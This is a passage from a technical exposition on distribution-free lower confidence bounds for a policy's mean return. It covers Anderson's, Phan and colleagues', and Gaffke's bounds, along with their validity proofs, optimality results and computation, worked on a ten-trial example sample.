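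The scaling also gives Eicker's band zero width outside the range of observed returns, where F̂ is 0 or 1, as if returns there were impossible. Eicker avoided this by using only the values between the smallest and largest observations. Diouf and Dufour add a small positive number δ to F̂(x)(1 − F̂(x)), which keeps the width above zero everywhere. A larger δ makes the width more nearly equal throughout, narrowing the band in the centre and widening it in the tails. They find c by simulating uniform samples, which guarantees coverage at every sample size, and report narrower bands than the standard ones in their simulations.

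None of these bands can dominate Anderson's bound with the exact width. The exact equal-width band contains a continuous CDF with probability exactly 1 − α. A band whose upper edge was lower in some places and never higher would contain the CDF less often, so it would not be valid. Any valid alternative must therefore have a higher upper edge somewhere. Suppose it is higher at points with i of the n returns below them. On a sample of i zeros and n − i ones, the mean bound depends only on the edge's height at those points, so the alternative gives a looser bound on that sample.

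An extreme example makes the trade-off visible. Suppose a band spends all of α on the probability of a return below the smallest one observed. For ten trials, that probability is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.259 with 95% confidence, and the band says nothing about higher values. The resulting lower bound is 0.741 times the smallest return. Here are both bounds on three samples of ten:

| Sample | Equal width (exact) | All of α on the lowest return |
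|---|---|---|
| Ten returns of 1 | 0.631 | 0.741 |
| The example sample | 0.490 | 0.459 |
| Nine returns of 1 and one of 0 | 0.531 | 0 |

The second band gives the highest possible bound on a perfect sample, but a single return of 0 makes it useless. The engineer has to choose the band before seeing the returns, because computing both bounds and reporting the higher one could raise the error probability above α.

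Romano and Wolf proved that no choice of band makes Anderson's method as precise as the normal approximation in large samples. In their proof, a single band gives intervals for the means of both X and X², and both intervals are correct whenever the true CDF lies in the band, which happens with probability at least 1 − α. If each interval were as narrow as the normal approximation's, each would be wrong with probability close to α. Because the two intervals' errors do not always occur together, the probability that at least one is wrong would exceed α, which contradicts the band's guarantee.

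Their own interval keeps the equal-width band but uses it to set a margin. For each distribution in the band, they calculate how far the average of n draws is likely to fall from the mean, and they use the largest of these distances as the margin. The band uses only a small part of α. As n grows, the band narrows around the true distribution, and the margin approaches that of the normal approximation. In their simulations with 30 uniform returns, their 95% interval had an average length of 0.26, compared with 0.46 for Anderson's and 0.20 for the normal approximation.

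However, the interval in those simulations does not have guaranteed coverage, because finding the largest margin requires a search over infinitely many distributions and Romano and Wolf checked only 152: 150 resampled from the data and the two edges of the band. They also derived an interval that has guaranteed coverage and is simple to compute, but found it much too wide for samples of reasonable size. Phan and colleagues later showed how to construct, for any band chosen in advance, a valid bound that is never looser than the one Anderson's method gives with that band.

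## Bounds built from a ranking of possible samples

Phan and colleagues improved on Anderson's bound with a method based on an idea from reliability testing. In 1957 Robert Buehler studied confidence limits for the product of two small probabilities, such as the chance that a component and its backup both fail. Tests of the two parts give a pair of failure counts. Many reasonable limits exist because it is not obvious whether two failures of one part suggest a higher or lower chance of joint failure than one failure of each. Buehler showed that if the statistician fixes a ranking of the possible results and requires the shortest valid intervals, only one limit remains.

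Stephen Fienberg, John Neter and R. A. Leitch brought the idea to auditing in 1977. Their method used a sample of a company's accounting entries to calculate an upper bound on the total error in its accounts. *A Lower Multinomial Bound for the Total Overstatement Error in Accounting Populations* extended the method to give a lower bound.

### The best bound for a given ranking

To apply the idea to a policy, the engineer ranks all possible samples of n returns from least to most favourable before testing. The usual way is to compute one number T(x) from each sample x, such as its average. The lower bound for the observed sample is then

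L(x) = the smallest mean of any distribution F for which P_F( T(X) ≥ T(x) ) > α.

The engineer discards every distribution for which the probability of a sample at least as favourable as the observed one is α or less, then reports the smallest mean among the rest (strictly, the greatest lower bound of those means).

To prove validity, let F be the true distribution. The samples that lead the engineer to discard F form the top of the ranking. Under F, the probability of drawing a sample ranked at least as high as the lowest of these is at most α. Every sample in the group ranks at least that high, so the whole group has probability at most α. (If the group has no lowest member, a limiting argument gives the same result.) For every sample outside the group, F is still a candidate, so L(x) cannot exceed the mean of F.

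No valid bound that respects the ranking can exceed L on any sample. Suppose that g is valid, never falls as the rank rises, and exceeds L(x) on some sample x. Then some candidate distribution G has a mean below g(x). Under G, a sample ranks at least as high as x with probability above α, and on all such samples g is at least g(x). So g would overstate the mean of G with probability above α, which contradicts its validity. *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability* (2026) gives essentially this argument in Buehler's original setting.

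Two bounds from earlier sections are the best for their rankings, so the engineer can improve on them only by changing the ranking. Ranking samples by how many returns are at least 0.6 gives the pass/fail bound, which is 0.44 for the example sample. Ranking them by the smallest return gives 0.46, the bound from the band that uses all of α on the lowest return.

Breaking ties in the ranking can only raise the bound, because fewer samples then count as at least as favourable as x, and the engineer can discard more distributions. Bissias and Learned-Miller (2026), in *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound*, prove the validity and optimality results for any complete ranking, including some that no single number can express, such as a ranking that compares one return first and uses the next only to settle ties.

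No ranking is best overall. In *On the admissibility of bounds on the mean*, Learned-Miller (2025) considers returns that can take only finitely many values. For at least two values, at least two trials, and any error level, he constructs two different valid bounds that no other valid bound dominates. Any valid bound that is tighter than one of these on some samples is therefore looser on others, so the engineer has to decide which samples matter most.

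### Replacing the search with random heights

Computing L(x) directly requires searching over every distribution on [0, 1]. Fienberg and colleagues limited the outcomes to a finite list, but Phan and colleagues point out that the computing time grows exponentially with the length of the list. Returns recorded to two decimal places allow about 47 trillion different samples of size ten. Phan and colleagues avoid the search by simulating uniform random numbers. They state the method for upper bounds; the lower-bound version follows.

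Their construction starts with a staircase. Sort the sample as x₁ ≤ … ≤ xₙ, set x₀ = 0, and choose heights u₁ ≤ … ≤ uₙ between 0 and 1. The stairstep CDF has height uᵢ between xᵢ₋₁ and xᵢ, and height 1 from the largest return upwards. Its mean is the induced mean:

m(x, u) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁)(1 − uᵢ).

Anderson's bound is the induced mean when the heights are fixed at the upper edge of his band. If the heights were the true values F(x₁), …, F(xₙ), the staircase would never be below the true CDF, so the induced mean could not exceed μ. The engineer does not know these values, but when F is continuous, she can treat them as n sorted uniform random numbers, as with Anderson's band.

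The engineer therefore draws n uniform numbers, sorts them and uses them as heights. For these heights, a computer finds the smallest induced mean of any sample y that ranks at least as high as x. Call this minimum B(x, u). The engineer repeats the procedure many times, and the bound is the α-quantile of the results. With 10,000 draws and α = 0.05, that is the 500th smallest. (Using only the observed sample, without the search over y, gives Gaffke's bound, which the next section covers.)

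The search over y is what makes the coverage proof work. Imagine a second set of trials Z from the same policy that ranks at least as high as x. The search includes Z, and with heights F(Z) its induced mean is at most μ, so B(x, F(Z)) is at most μ too. Since F(Z) behaves like a set of sorted uniform numbers U,

P_F( T(Z) ≥ T(x) ) ≤ P_U( B(x, U) ≤ μ ).

If the bound for x is above μ, then μ lies below the α-quantile of B(x, U), so the right-hand side of the inequality is at most α. The left-hand side is therefore also at most α, so x is in the top group from the earlier proof, which has probability at most α. Phan and colleagues also prove the inequality for distributions with jumps, and it holds for any function T.

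For pass/fail data, the method gives the Clopper–Pearson bound if it ranks samples by their number of successes and searches only over samples of zeros and ones. When the observed sample has k successes, the lowest induced mean belongs to a sample with exactly k successes and equals 1 minus the (n − k + 1)th smallest uniform number. This quantity has a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution, whose α-quantile is the Clopper–Pearson lower bound.

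### Why it is never looser than Anderson's bound

Phan and colleagues obtain a bound at least as tight as Anderson's by ranking samples by A(x), Anderson's bound on sample x. With probability at least 1 − α, every random height uᵢ is at or below the corresponding height of Anderson's band. The induced mean of any sample y is then at least A(y), because lower heights give a higher mean. The search includes only samples with A(y) ≥ A(x), so the minimum B(x, u) is at least A(x). The α-quantile of B(x, u) is therefore also at least A(x).

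The table compares the two bounds for ten trials at α = 0.05, using the exact width for Anderson's band.

| Sample | Anderson | Ranked by Anderson's bound |
|---|---|---|
| Ten returns of 1 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| The example sample | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Nine returns of 1 and one of 0 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

The new bound improves on Anderson's only because it uses the largest possible return, which Anderson's formula ignores. A sample of six returns of 0 and four of 15.6 would have the same Anderson bound as the example sample, 0.49. If returns had no maximum, the search would have to include such samples, and Phan and colleagues prove that the two bounds would then be equal. With a maximum of 1, the search can exclude them. For ten trials at α = 0.05, their theorem implies that the new bound is strictly tighter whenever Anderson's exceeds 0.031.

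A different ranking can still do better on particular samples. For ten returns of 0.8, ranking by the smallest return gives a bound of 0.593, while no valid bound that ranks by Anderson's formula can exceed 0.576. This limit comes from a policy that scores 0.951 with probability 0.606 and 0 otherwise, which has a mean of 0.576. With probability just over 5%, at least nine of its ten returns are 0.951, and Anderson's formula ranks those samples at least as high as ten returns of 0.8.

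Phan and colleagues tested their bound on three distributions between 0 and 1: uniform, Beta(1, 5), which produces mostly low values and a few high ones, and its mirror image Beta(5, 1). At each sample size they drew 10,000 samples and averaged the upper bounds at α = 0.05. Ranking samples by Anderson's bound gave tighter bounds on average than Hoeffding's and Maurer and Pontil's methods for all three distributions. The gain over Anderson's bound was clear for Beta(1, 5) and close to zero for Beta(5, 1). For lower bounds the pattern reverses, so the method helps most when returns are mostly high with an occasional low one, as is typical of a good policy that sometimes fails.

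They also ranked samples by the average of their squared values, which gave substantially tighter upper bounds than ranking by Anderson's formula. The equivalent for a lower bound is to rank by the average squared shortfall from 1, so that one very bad trial counts for more than several slightly disappointing ones. Student's t method was unsafe for small samples, with an error rate above 5% on the uniform and Beta(1, 5) distributions.

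The bound takes little computation. When T is a weighted sum of the sorted returns, as Anderson's bound is, each draw requires solving a linear program with n variables and 2n constraints. Phan and colleagues report that the calculation takes a few seconds for 50 trials and 10,000 draws. The bound depends on the sample only through T(x), so an engineer can prepare a table of bounds in advance.

The simulation adds a small error, because the 500th smallest of 10,000 results can lie above the true 5% quantile. Phan and colleagues prove a correction for this error, but the number of draws it needs grows exponentially with n. For the example sample, keeping the loss within 0.1 would take more than 10¹⁴ draws. It is simpler to report the 420th smallest result. That result exceeds the true 4.9% quantile with probability below 0.1%, so the total error probability remains within 5%.

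### Every valid bound underestimates the same kind of minimum

The 2021 bound can be lower than L(x), the best bound for its ranking, because the proof replaces the exact probability P_F(T(Z) ≥ T(x)) with something larger. Phan and Learned-Miller return to the exact problem and observe that a bound f is valid exactly when it never exceeds L_f, the smallest mean found by the minimisation when f itself is the ranking. If f is valid, the optimality argument shows that L_f(x) is at least f(x) on every sample. Conversely, if f never exceeds L_f, then f is valid because L_f is. Every valid bound, including Hoeffding's hand-derived formula, is therefore a relaxation in the optimisation sense, an easier calculation whose answer is never above the true minimum.

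Replacing a valid bound f with L_f can improve it, and the same replacement repairs an invalid bound. For example, Student's t limit lacks guaranteed coverage, but it still ranks samples, and the smallest mean for that ranking is a valid bound. A single sample on which f exceeds L_f proves f invalid.

The minimum has a known formula in one case. Suppose that returns cannot be negative, have no known maximum, and that the engineer ranks samples by their average. Using an inequality due to Tomasz Łuczak and colleagues, Phan and Learned-Miller show that the best bound is

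L(x) = (x₁ + … + xₙ) · (1 − (1 − α)^(1/n)).

The formula holds for two trials when α is below 0.64, for three when α is below 0.63, and for 5 to 10,000 trials when α is at most 0.3. The theorem does not cover four trials. If returns have a maximum of 1, the formula also requires the observed returns to add up to no more than 1.

With no maximum, the formula gives the example sample a bound of 0.043. The worst case is a policy that scores 8.4 about once in 200 trials and 0 otherwise. Ten trials include at least one 8.4 in 5% of tests, and a single 8.4 is enough to bring the average up to 0.84. More trials barely help, because at α = 0.05 the bound stays near 5.1% of the sample average for every n, while Markov's inequality alone gives 5%. The average is therefore a poor ranking when returns have no maximum. Anderson's formula, which gives 0.49 under the same assumption, is a much better ranking.

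When the maximum is 1, the returns of a good policy add up to far more than 1, so the formula does not apply. The best bound for ranking by the average is then at least 0.47 for the example sample, since the kl bound is valid and uses the same ranking. It is at most 0.57, because a policy that scores 0.934 with probability 0.606 and 0 otherwise has a mean of 0.566 and averages at least 0.84 in just over 5% of tests.

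### Computing the minimum with a mixed-integer program

For other rankings, Phan and Learned-Miller compute a lower estimate of the minimum. They first restrict returns to m equally spaced scores. This changes the minimum mean by at most 1/m, so they subtract 1/m from the result to keep it valid. The condition on the probability is harder to handle because, written out in full, it can contain on the order of mⁿ terms, each a product of n unknown probabilities. For ten trials and 100 scores, that is about 10²⁰ terms.

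Uniform random numbers again simplify the problem. Suppose that T never falls when a return rises. The probability that a new sample ranks at least as high as x then equals the probability that, for n uniform numbers Uᵢ, some sample y ranks at least as high as x and satisfies

Uᵢ ≤ P_F( X ≥ yᵢ ) for every i.

The unknown probabilities now appear only in linear inequalities. The program draws N sets of uniform numbers and attaches a yes-or-no variable to each set. It then searches for the distribution with the smallest mean that satisfies the inequalities for a share of the sets just below α. If T is also linear, the result is a mixed-integer linear program, a standard optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Its size grows in proportion to m and n.

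An unlucky draw could make the computed minimum too high. Phan and Learned-Miller therefore solve ten programs with fresh random numbers, keep the lowest answer, and set aside 0.001 of α to cover the remaining risk. Each answer has at least an even chance of being no higher than the exact minimum for the chosen grid, so all ten are too high with probability at most 1 in 1,024. A single program could limit the risk to the same level, but it would need 9,568 sets of uniform numbers if the required share fell from 5% to 3%, and about 3.5 million if it fell only to 4.8%.

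Phan and Learned-Miller ran only small experiments. With three trials, α = 0.1 and 100 sets of uniform numbers, the program's bound was higher than Hoeffding's at sample averages of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. With ten trials, they chose an Anderson bound of 0.65, and the program gave a higher bound. This was an easy case because Anderson's formula can give at most 0.68 with ten trials at this α, while a perfect sample could support a bound of 0.79. The results varied considerably between repetitions, which they attribute to the small number of random sets.

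The program can use facts about a policy's scores that Hoeffding's bound does not use. Suppose a delivery robot scores 0 if it fails and between 0.5 and 1 if it arrives. Adding the constraint that no score lies between 0 and 0.5 shrinks the set of candidate distributions and can raise the bound.

Phan and Learned-Miller acknowledge several limitations. Each program takes minutes to run on a laptop, although later users can look up results in a table indexed by T(x). The method requires returns between 0 and 1 and a ranking that never falls when a return rises. The second requirement rules out Student's t limit, since raising the highest return can increase the sample variance enough to lower the limit. A repaired version of Student's method therefore exists in theory, but this program cannot yet compute it. They also have not proved that the computed bound approaches the exact minimum as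 the number of random sets grows, so replacing a valid bound with the program's output can sometimes make it looser. Because the result has no formula, it cannot replace Hoeffding's bound in a mathematical proof.

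## Gaffke's bound and the proof that it is valid

The method of Phan and colleagues draws random heights for a staircase, then searches for the least favourable sample to combine with them. Gaffke's bound uses the same random heights without the search, which makes it simpler and tighter. Norbert Gaffke proposed it in 2004, but nobody proved it valid for every distribution and sample size until July 2026.

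### A random average of the returns and a zero

To compute the bound, the engineer adds one extra value, 0, to the n observed returns. She draws n + 1 random weights that add up to 1 and takes the weighted average of the n + 1 values:

A = D₀·0 + D₁x₁ + … + Dₙxₙ.

The weights follow the uniform Dirichlet distribution, under which all sets of nonnegative weights that add up to 1 are equally likely. Cutting the interval from 0 to 1 at n uniformly random points gives n + 1 pieces whose lengths can serve as the weights. Gaffke's lower bound is the α-quantile of the random average A, meaning the value that A falls below with probability α. For the example sample, A has a mean of 0.764, a standard deviation of 0.076 and a 5% quantile of 0.617.

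The extra 0 stands for bad outcomes that the sample may have missed. If all ten returns are 1, the average is 1 − D₀, and its 5% quantile is 0.741, the highest value possible for ten trials (see section 1). Without the extra 0, the average would always be 1, and the engineer would conclude that the policy is perfect. If the engineer could prove that no return falls below 0.5, she would add 0.5 instead of 0, and the bound for the example sample would rise to 0.736.

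Learned-Miller and Thomas reached the same bound by way of the staircase. For sorted returns x₁ ≤ … ≤ xₙ and sorted uniform heights u₁ ≤ … ≤ uₙ, the induced mean is the sum of the terms (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁)(1 − uᵢ). Collecting everything that multiplies each return gives

m(x, u) = Σᵢ xᵢ(uᵢ₊₁ − uᵢ), with uₙ₊₁ = 1.

Each return is now multiplied by the gap between two neighbouring heights. The remaining gap, from 0 to u₁, is the weight on the extra 0. Since the heights are n random cuts of the interval from 0 to 1, the gaps are uniform Dirichlet weights, and the induced mean has the same distribution as A. (Learned-Miller and Thomas stated their version as an upper bound, with an extra 1 in place of the extra 0.)

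This form also shows why the bound is tight. The observed sample is among those that Phan and colleagues search, so its induced mean is never below the minimum they find. Gaffke's bound is therefore at least as high as the bound their method gives for any ranking, and so it is never looser than Anderson's bound or Hoeffding's.

For pass/fail data, the random average is the total weight on the k successes, which has a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution. The α-quantile of this distribution is the Clopper–Pearson lower bound. For example, nine successes and one failure give a lower bound of 0.606, compared with 0.58 from the ranking method and 0.53 from Anderson's bound.

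### Working out the example sample

When every return lies above the bound, the quantile has a simple formula. The derivation uses another way to draw the weights: take n + 1 independent exponential variables E₀, …, Eₙ with mean 1 and divide each by their total. The random average is then at most t exactly when

(x₁ − t)E₁ + … + (xₙ − t)Eₙ ≤ t·E₀.

If every return is at least t, the left-hand side cannot be negative. E₀ exceeds a nonnegative number s with probability e^(−s), so the probability of the inequality is the expected value of e^(−s), where s is the left-hand side divided by t. This expected value is a product with one factor for each return. Since e^(−cE) has expected value 1/(1 + c) for an exponential variable E with mean 1, the factor for return xᵢ is t/xᵢ. Hence

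P(A ≤ t) = tⁿ / (x₁x₂⋯xₙ).

Setting this equal to α gives the lower bound

L = (α · x₁x₂⋯xₙ)^(1/n).

The product of the ten example returns is 0.1597. Multiplying it by 0.05 gives 0.00798, and the tenth root of that is 0.617. The lowest return is 0.62, so the condition holds narrowly. The result also equals the geometric mean of the returns, 0.832, multiplied by 0.741, the bound for a perfect sample.

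For the same sample, Hoeffding's bound is 0.45, Anderson's with the exact width is 0.49, and ranking samples by Anderson's formula gives 0.53. Of the four bounds, only Gaffke's would let the engineer certify the policy at a threshold of 0.6 after ten trials.

A return below the bound changes the formula. Suppose the policy had crashed in its worst trial and scored 0 instead of 0.62. The observed 0 joins the extra 0, and the same method gives

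P(A ≤ t) = t⁹/(x₂⋯x₁₀) · (1 + Σᵢ(1 − t/xᵢ)),

where the sum covers the nine remaining returns. The bound falls to 0.52. The crash lowers the sample average by 0.06 but the bound by about 0.10, because it makes a high rate of undetected crashes more plausible.

### From conjecture to theorem

Without the search, the coverage proof no longer works. If the heights were the true values F(x₁), …, F(xₙ), the induced mean could not exceed μ. But those values depend on the sample, and a sample of high returns has high values of F. Gaffke's method draws its heights independently of the returns, so the argument for the true heights does not apply to them.

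The problem arose in hypothesis testing. *Nonparametric one-sided testing for the mean and related extremum problems* (Gaffke, 2004) followed up on work that Wang and Zhao had published a year earlier on testing whether the mean of a nonnegative variable exceeds a given value. A most powerful test exists for a single observation. Wang and Zhao found that, surprisingly, one also exists for two observations, among tests that ignore the order of the observations and never become less likely to conclude that the mean exceeds the given value when an observation increases.

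In a second preprint, *Three test statistics for a nonparametric one-sided hypothesis on the mean* (2004), Gaffke compared three candidates for a p-value. Two came from Wang and Zhao: a statistic W and the likelihood ratio statistic R. The third was his own:

K(x) = P( D₁x₁ + … + Dₙxₙ ≤ 1 ).

This is the probability that the random average is at most 1, and it is the p-value for the hypothesis that the mean is at most 1. Dividing every return by a candidate mean, as in section 1, gives a test of that candidate. Inverting these tests gives the α-quantile of A.

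In a paper published in 2005, Gaffke showed that W ≤ K ≤ R on every sample, so W rejects most readily and R least. All three are valid for up to two observations. With three or more, W rejects true hypotheses too often, and it was not known whether K and R are valid. Numerical evidence and a large-sample result led Gaffke to conjecture that K is valid for every sample size, which would make R valid too. The numerical evidence also suggested that this holds when the observations have different distributions.

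In 2019, Learned-Miller and Thomas rediscovered the bound without knowing of Gaffke's paper and made the same conjecture. They proved it for policies that score either 0 or one other value c. Such policies are the most likely to break a lower bound, because one that fails often can still succeed ten times in a row. Both the mean return and Gaffke's bound are c times what they would be for pass/fail data, so the bound holds because the Clopper–Pearson bound does. They also simulated many other distributions and found no violation.

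Vlassis and Thomas (2026), in *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables*, settled the question with an eight-page paper posted on 9 July. Their theorem concerns independent nonnegative variables X₁, …, Xₙ, which need not be identically distributed. If every Xᵢ has mean at most 1, then

P( K(X₁, …, Xₙ) ≤ α ) ≤ α for every α from 0 to 1 and every n ≥ 1.

Gaffke had already reduced the problem to variables that take only two values. Every nonnegative variable with mean at most 1 is a mixture of constants no greater than 1 and variables with mean exactly 1 that take one value below 1 and one above. For instance, a variable spread evenly between 0 and 2 is a mixture of variables that take two equally likely values, such as 0.7 and 1.3. The probability that the test wrongly rejects a mixture is an average of the probabilities for its components, so if that probability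 stays within the allowed limit for all the two-valued variables, it does so for all the others.

Fu, Han and colleagues (2026) report in *Sharp small-deviation inequalities for sums of independent nonnegative random variables* that Gaffke had proved the two-valued case for n = 2 and checked it numerically up to n = 15. They point out that Vlassis and Thomas handle this case with a probability distribution over a chain of nested sets, a device familiar from combinatorial optimisation. Fu and colleagues' computer-checked proof, written in Lean, includes the Vlassis–Thomas theorem. Within three weeks the theorem had also led to two proofs of Feige's conjecture, one by Fu and colleagues and one by Nie and Wei (2026) in *On Feige's Conjecture*. Both groups worked with OpenAI's models. The conjecture is that a sum of independent nonnegative variables with means at most 1 is less than its expected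 value plus 1 with probability at least 1/e.

### Trials with different distributions

The theorem covers some tests in which conditions change from trial to trial. For example, if the delivery robot has the same mean return in its 500 day trials as in its 500 night trials, Gaffke's bound is valid even if the night returns vary far more. Anderson's bound is therefore valid too, since it never exceeds Gaffke's.

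If the two means differ, the guarantee is weaker. Bissias and Learned-Miller show that it then applies to the larger mean and not to the average. For a robot that averages 0.9 by day and 0.7 by night, the theorem guarantees only that the bound will rarely exceed 0.9. To bound the average of 0.8, the engineer still has to randomise the conditions or use Hoeffding's bound.

### How far the bound can be improved

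On the example sample, no valid method that lets each trial have its own distribution can give a bound above 0.617. Suppose a method gave 0.618, and that trial i of ten scores exactly xᵢ with probability 0.6175/xᵢ and 0 otherwise. Each trial then has a mean of 0.6175, and the ten trials reproduce the example sample with probability 0.6175¹⁰/0.1597, or 5.05%. The method would therefore overstate the mean more than 5% of the time, so it would not be valid at α = 0.05. The same argument works for every sample whose returns all lie above Gaffke's bound. It does not apply to methods that assume identically distributed returns, which could give a higher bound on this sample.

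Gaffke's bound can be tightened slightly on some samples that include returns below it. Ming, Ramdas and colleagues, in *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means*, prove that Gaffke's method is inadmissible, meaning that another valid method is at least as tight on every sample and tighter on some. For two observations, they found the best replacement for Gaffke's p-value, the only admissible one that dominates it. With returns of 0.02 and 1, the replacement raises the 95% lower bound from 0.035 to 0.038. At 95% confidence, it helps only when the smaller return is above zero and less than a twentieth of the larger one.

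For three or more trials, Ming and colleagues give an explicit improvement of the two-sided 95% interval. The new lower end is the larger of the old one and the smallest of three numbers: the lowest return divided by about 0.6, the second-lowest return, and the highest return divided by 56. With returns between 0 and 1, the last number is at most 0.018, so the change matters only when the lower end is too low for the policy to be certified. With ten trials, the change raises the lower end by less than three millionths. Ming and colleagues also describe a way to extend any such improvement until no further one is possible, but the result depends on the order of the steps, and they expect no substantial gain in ordinary applications.

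The engineer can also use a random number to tighten the bound. Ming and colleagues show that when all the returns lie above the candidate mean, the engineer may multiply the p-value by a uniform random number and keep the same error level. For the example sample, this would raise the bound from 0.617 to at most 0.62, the lowest return. But two engineers with identical data could then reach different verdicts.

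### Three senses in which the width is the best possible

Although small improvements exist, Ming and colleagues prove that no valid interval can be appreciably narrower than Gaffke's in large samples. The proof covers three settings, all with independent and identically distributed returns, which differ in how the error level α changes as the number of trials n grows.

In the ordinary setting, α stays fixed. The lower bound is then

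L ≈ X̄ − z·s/√n,

where z is the normal quantile, 1.645 for α = 0.05, and the error in the approximation shrinks faster than 1/√n. This is the margin that the normal approximation gives, and Romano and Wolf had proved that Anderson's method cannot reach it with any band. Gaffke's method reaches it because an average with many random weights is approximately normal, with a mean close to X̄ and a standard deviation close to s/√n. The known-variance formula behind the empirical Bernstein bounds has a multiplier of √(2 ln(1/α)), or 2.45, in place of 1.645. Gaffke's method is not alone in this first sense, since an interval by Morgane Austern and Lester Mackey has the same limiting width.

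The second setting lets α shrink as n grows, but more slowly than exponentially. For example, an engineer who tests as many policies as she runs trials might divide a total error probability of 0.05 equally among them, so that α = 0.05/n for each policy. The best possible margin in this setting is σ√(2 ln(1/α)/n). The probability that a valid interval is narrower than this by a fixed percentage tends to zero. The ratio of Gaffke's margin to the best possible margin tends to 1.

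In the third setting, α shrinks exponentially with the number of trials n, as e^(−cn) for some constant c. This is the case when someone demands extreme confidence from relatively few trials. Extra trials no longer bring the bound up to the true mean, because the stricter error level offsets their benefit. If a policy always scores 0.84, Gaffke's bound is 0.84·α^(1/n) = 0.84·e^(−c) for any number of trials. With c = 0.3, which is roughly ln(1/α)/n for ten trials at α = 0.05, the bound stays at 0.62.

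The limit for other policies depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. If a distribution G has divergence d from the true distribution of the tested policy's returns, n returns drawn from G look like typical returns of that policy with probability about e^(−dn). A bound whose error level is e^(−cn) therefore cannot rule out G when d is less than c. The best possible lower bound is the smallest mean among the distributions with divergence at most c, and Gaffke's bound converges to it. The optimised betting bound has the same limit, but Ming and colleagues know of no interval besides Gaffke's that is efficient in all three senses.

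The first two results require some variation in the returns. For a policy that always scores μ, both formulas would give a margin of zero, but Gaffke's margin is μ(1 − α^(1/n)), which shrinks like 1/n. At μ = 0.84 and α = 0.05, this margin is about 2.5/n.

### The best bound for its own ranking

Bissias and Learned-Miller prove that if a valid bound ranks samples in the same order as Gaffke's, it is no higher than Gaffke's on any sample. Their proof compares each sample with one whose returns are all equal. When all n returns equal s, Gaffke's bound is s·α^(1/n). The example sample therefore has the same bound, and the same rank, as ten returns of 0.832.

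A policy that scores 0.832 with a probability slightly above 0.741, and 0 otherwise, has a mean only slightly above 0.617. In more than 5% of tests, all ten of its returns are 0.832. Any method that ranks this sample equal to the example sample must give both the same bound. If that bound were noticeably above 0.617, it would exceed this policy's mean in more than 5% of tests. The same argument applies to every other sample, because each has the same rank as some sample of equal returns.

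The result is compatible with inadmissibility because the improved bounds use a different ranking. For two trials, Gaffke's method ranks returns of 0.02 and 1 as equal to two returns of 0.157, while the improved method ranks them as equal to two returns of 0.171.

### Computing the bound

Simulation is the easiest way to compute the bound when the simple formula does not apply. Phan and Learned-Miller draw many sets of random heights, compute the induced mean of the observed returns for each set, and take the required quantile of these means. Unlike the 2021 method, this needs no optimisation, but the estimated quantile still has random error, so the engineer should again report a value slightly below it.

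An exact formula also exists. Write a₀ = 0 for the extra value and a₁, …, aₙ for the returns. If they are all different, then

P(A ≤ t) = Σᵢ (t − aᵢ)ⁿ / Πⱼ≠ᵢ (aⱼ − aᵢ),

where the sum includes only the values aᵢ below t. When t is below every return, only the term for a₀ remains, and it is the simple formula derived above. When returns are nearly equal, some denominators are tiny, and the formula subtracts huge numbers from one another. Ming and colleagues avoid the resulting rounding errors by treating the density of A as a B-spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces that join at the values aᵢ. They integrate the spline and find the quantile by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

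*Exact, narrow and fast* (Abraham, 2026) gives a much quicker method for returns that take a limited number of values, such as ratings from 1 to 5. Trials with the same score can share one weight, so the calculation depends on the number of different scores and hardly at all on the number of trials. Abraham writes the probability that A falls below a given value as a Fourier integral and chooses the path of integration to preserve relative accuracy even for very small probabilities. Finding the quantile then takes 2.6 evaluations on average. Computing an interval takes 0.15 to 0.3 milliseconds for three or more different scores, whatever the sample size.

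Speed and accuracy matter most at extreme confidence levels. Abraham calculates that estimating a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷ to ten digits by simulation would take about 2 × 10²⁶ draws. The new algorithm has no proven error limit, but in 40,000 random problems with up to 20 scores and three million trials, the error in its endpoints was at most 10⁻¹² times the range of the scores. Abraham has published the algorithm as a package for Python and R.

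An engineer with continuous returns can still use the fast method by rounding every return down to two decimal places. Rounding down cannot raise the mean, so a valid lower bound on the mean of the rounded returns is also valid for the original returns. Rounding lowers the bound by at most about 0.01.

### Independent trials and a fixed sample size

The theorem requires independent trials. Suppose a policy succeeds in half of all situations, but the simulator reuses one random seed for all ten trials of a test. Half of all tests then show ten successes, and in those tests Gaffke's bound is 0.741, above the true mean of 0.5.

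Ming and colleagues discuss an alternative called SymPol that tolerates some dependence. It needs only that the expected value of each return, given all the others, is at most μ. Its lower bound is the largest of the numbers

(α·Aₖ)^(1/k), for k from 1 to n,

where Aₖ is the average product of k different returns from the sample. For k = n this is the simple formula above, so on the example sample SymPol also gives 0.617. It is never tighter than Gaffke's bound and is often looser. In simulations with 30 observations, Ming and colleagues tested the hypothesis that the mean is at most 1 when it was in fact 1.2. Across seven distributions, Gaffke's test at α = 0.05 detected the difference between 1.3 and 2.6 times as often as SymPol.

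The engineer must also fix the number of trials before looking at the results. *Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means* (2026) describes Gaffke's statistic as a fixed-time p-value and notes that the proof of its validity is not an optional-stopping argument. The paper allows an independent pilot study, so an engineer may choose n from a few preliminary trials if she leaves them out of the bound.

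Checking the bound during a test and stopping as soon as it reaches the threshold raises the error probability. Suppose the threshold is a success rate of 0.8 at 95% confidence. Either 14 successes in 14 trials or 21 in 22 is enough to certify a policy. An engineer certifies after 14 trials if there are no failures, and otherwise continues to 22 and certifies if there is only one failure. A policy with a success rate just below 0.8 has a 4.4% chance of passing the first check and a 2.6% chance of failing the first but passing the second. The total error probability is 7.0%, although each check on its own keeps it below 5%, and every further check would increase the total.

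## Betting bounds and certification while data arrive

An engineer testing an excellent policy wants to stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient, but two looks at the data raised the error probability of a fixed-sample bound from 5% to 7.0%. Betting bounds allow any number of looks. In *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) construct them by imagining a gambler who bets against a candidate value for the mean return. If the gambler's wealth grows large enough, the engineer rejects that candidate.

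### A game for each candidate mean

To test whether the mean is m or less, the gambler starts with a capital of 1. Each return X multiplies the capital by

1 + λ(X − m).

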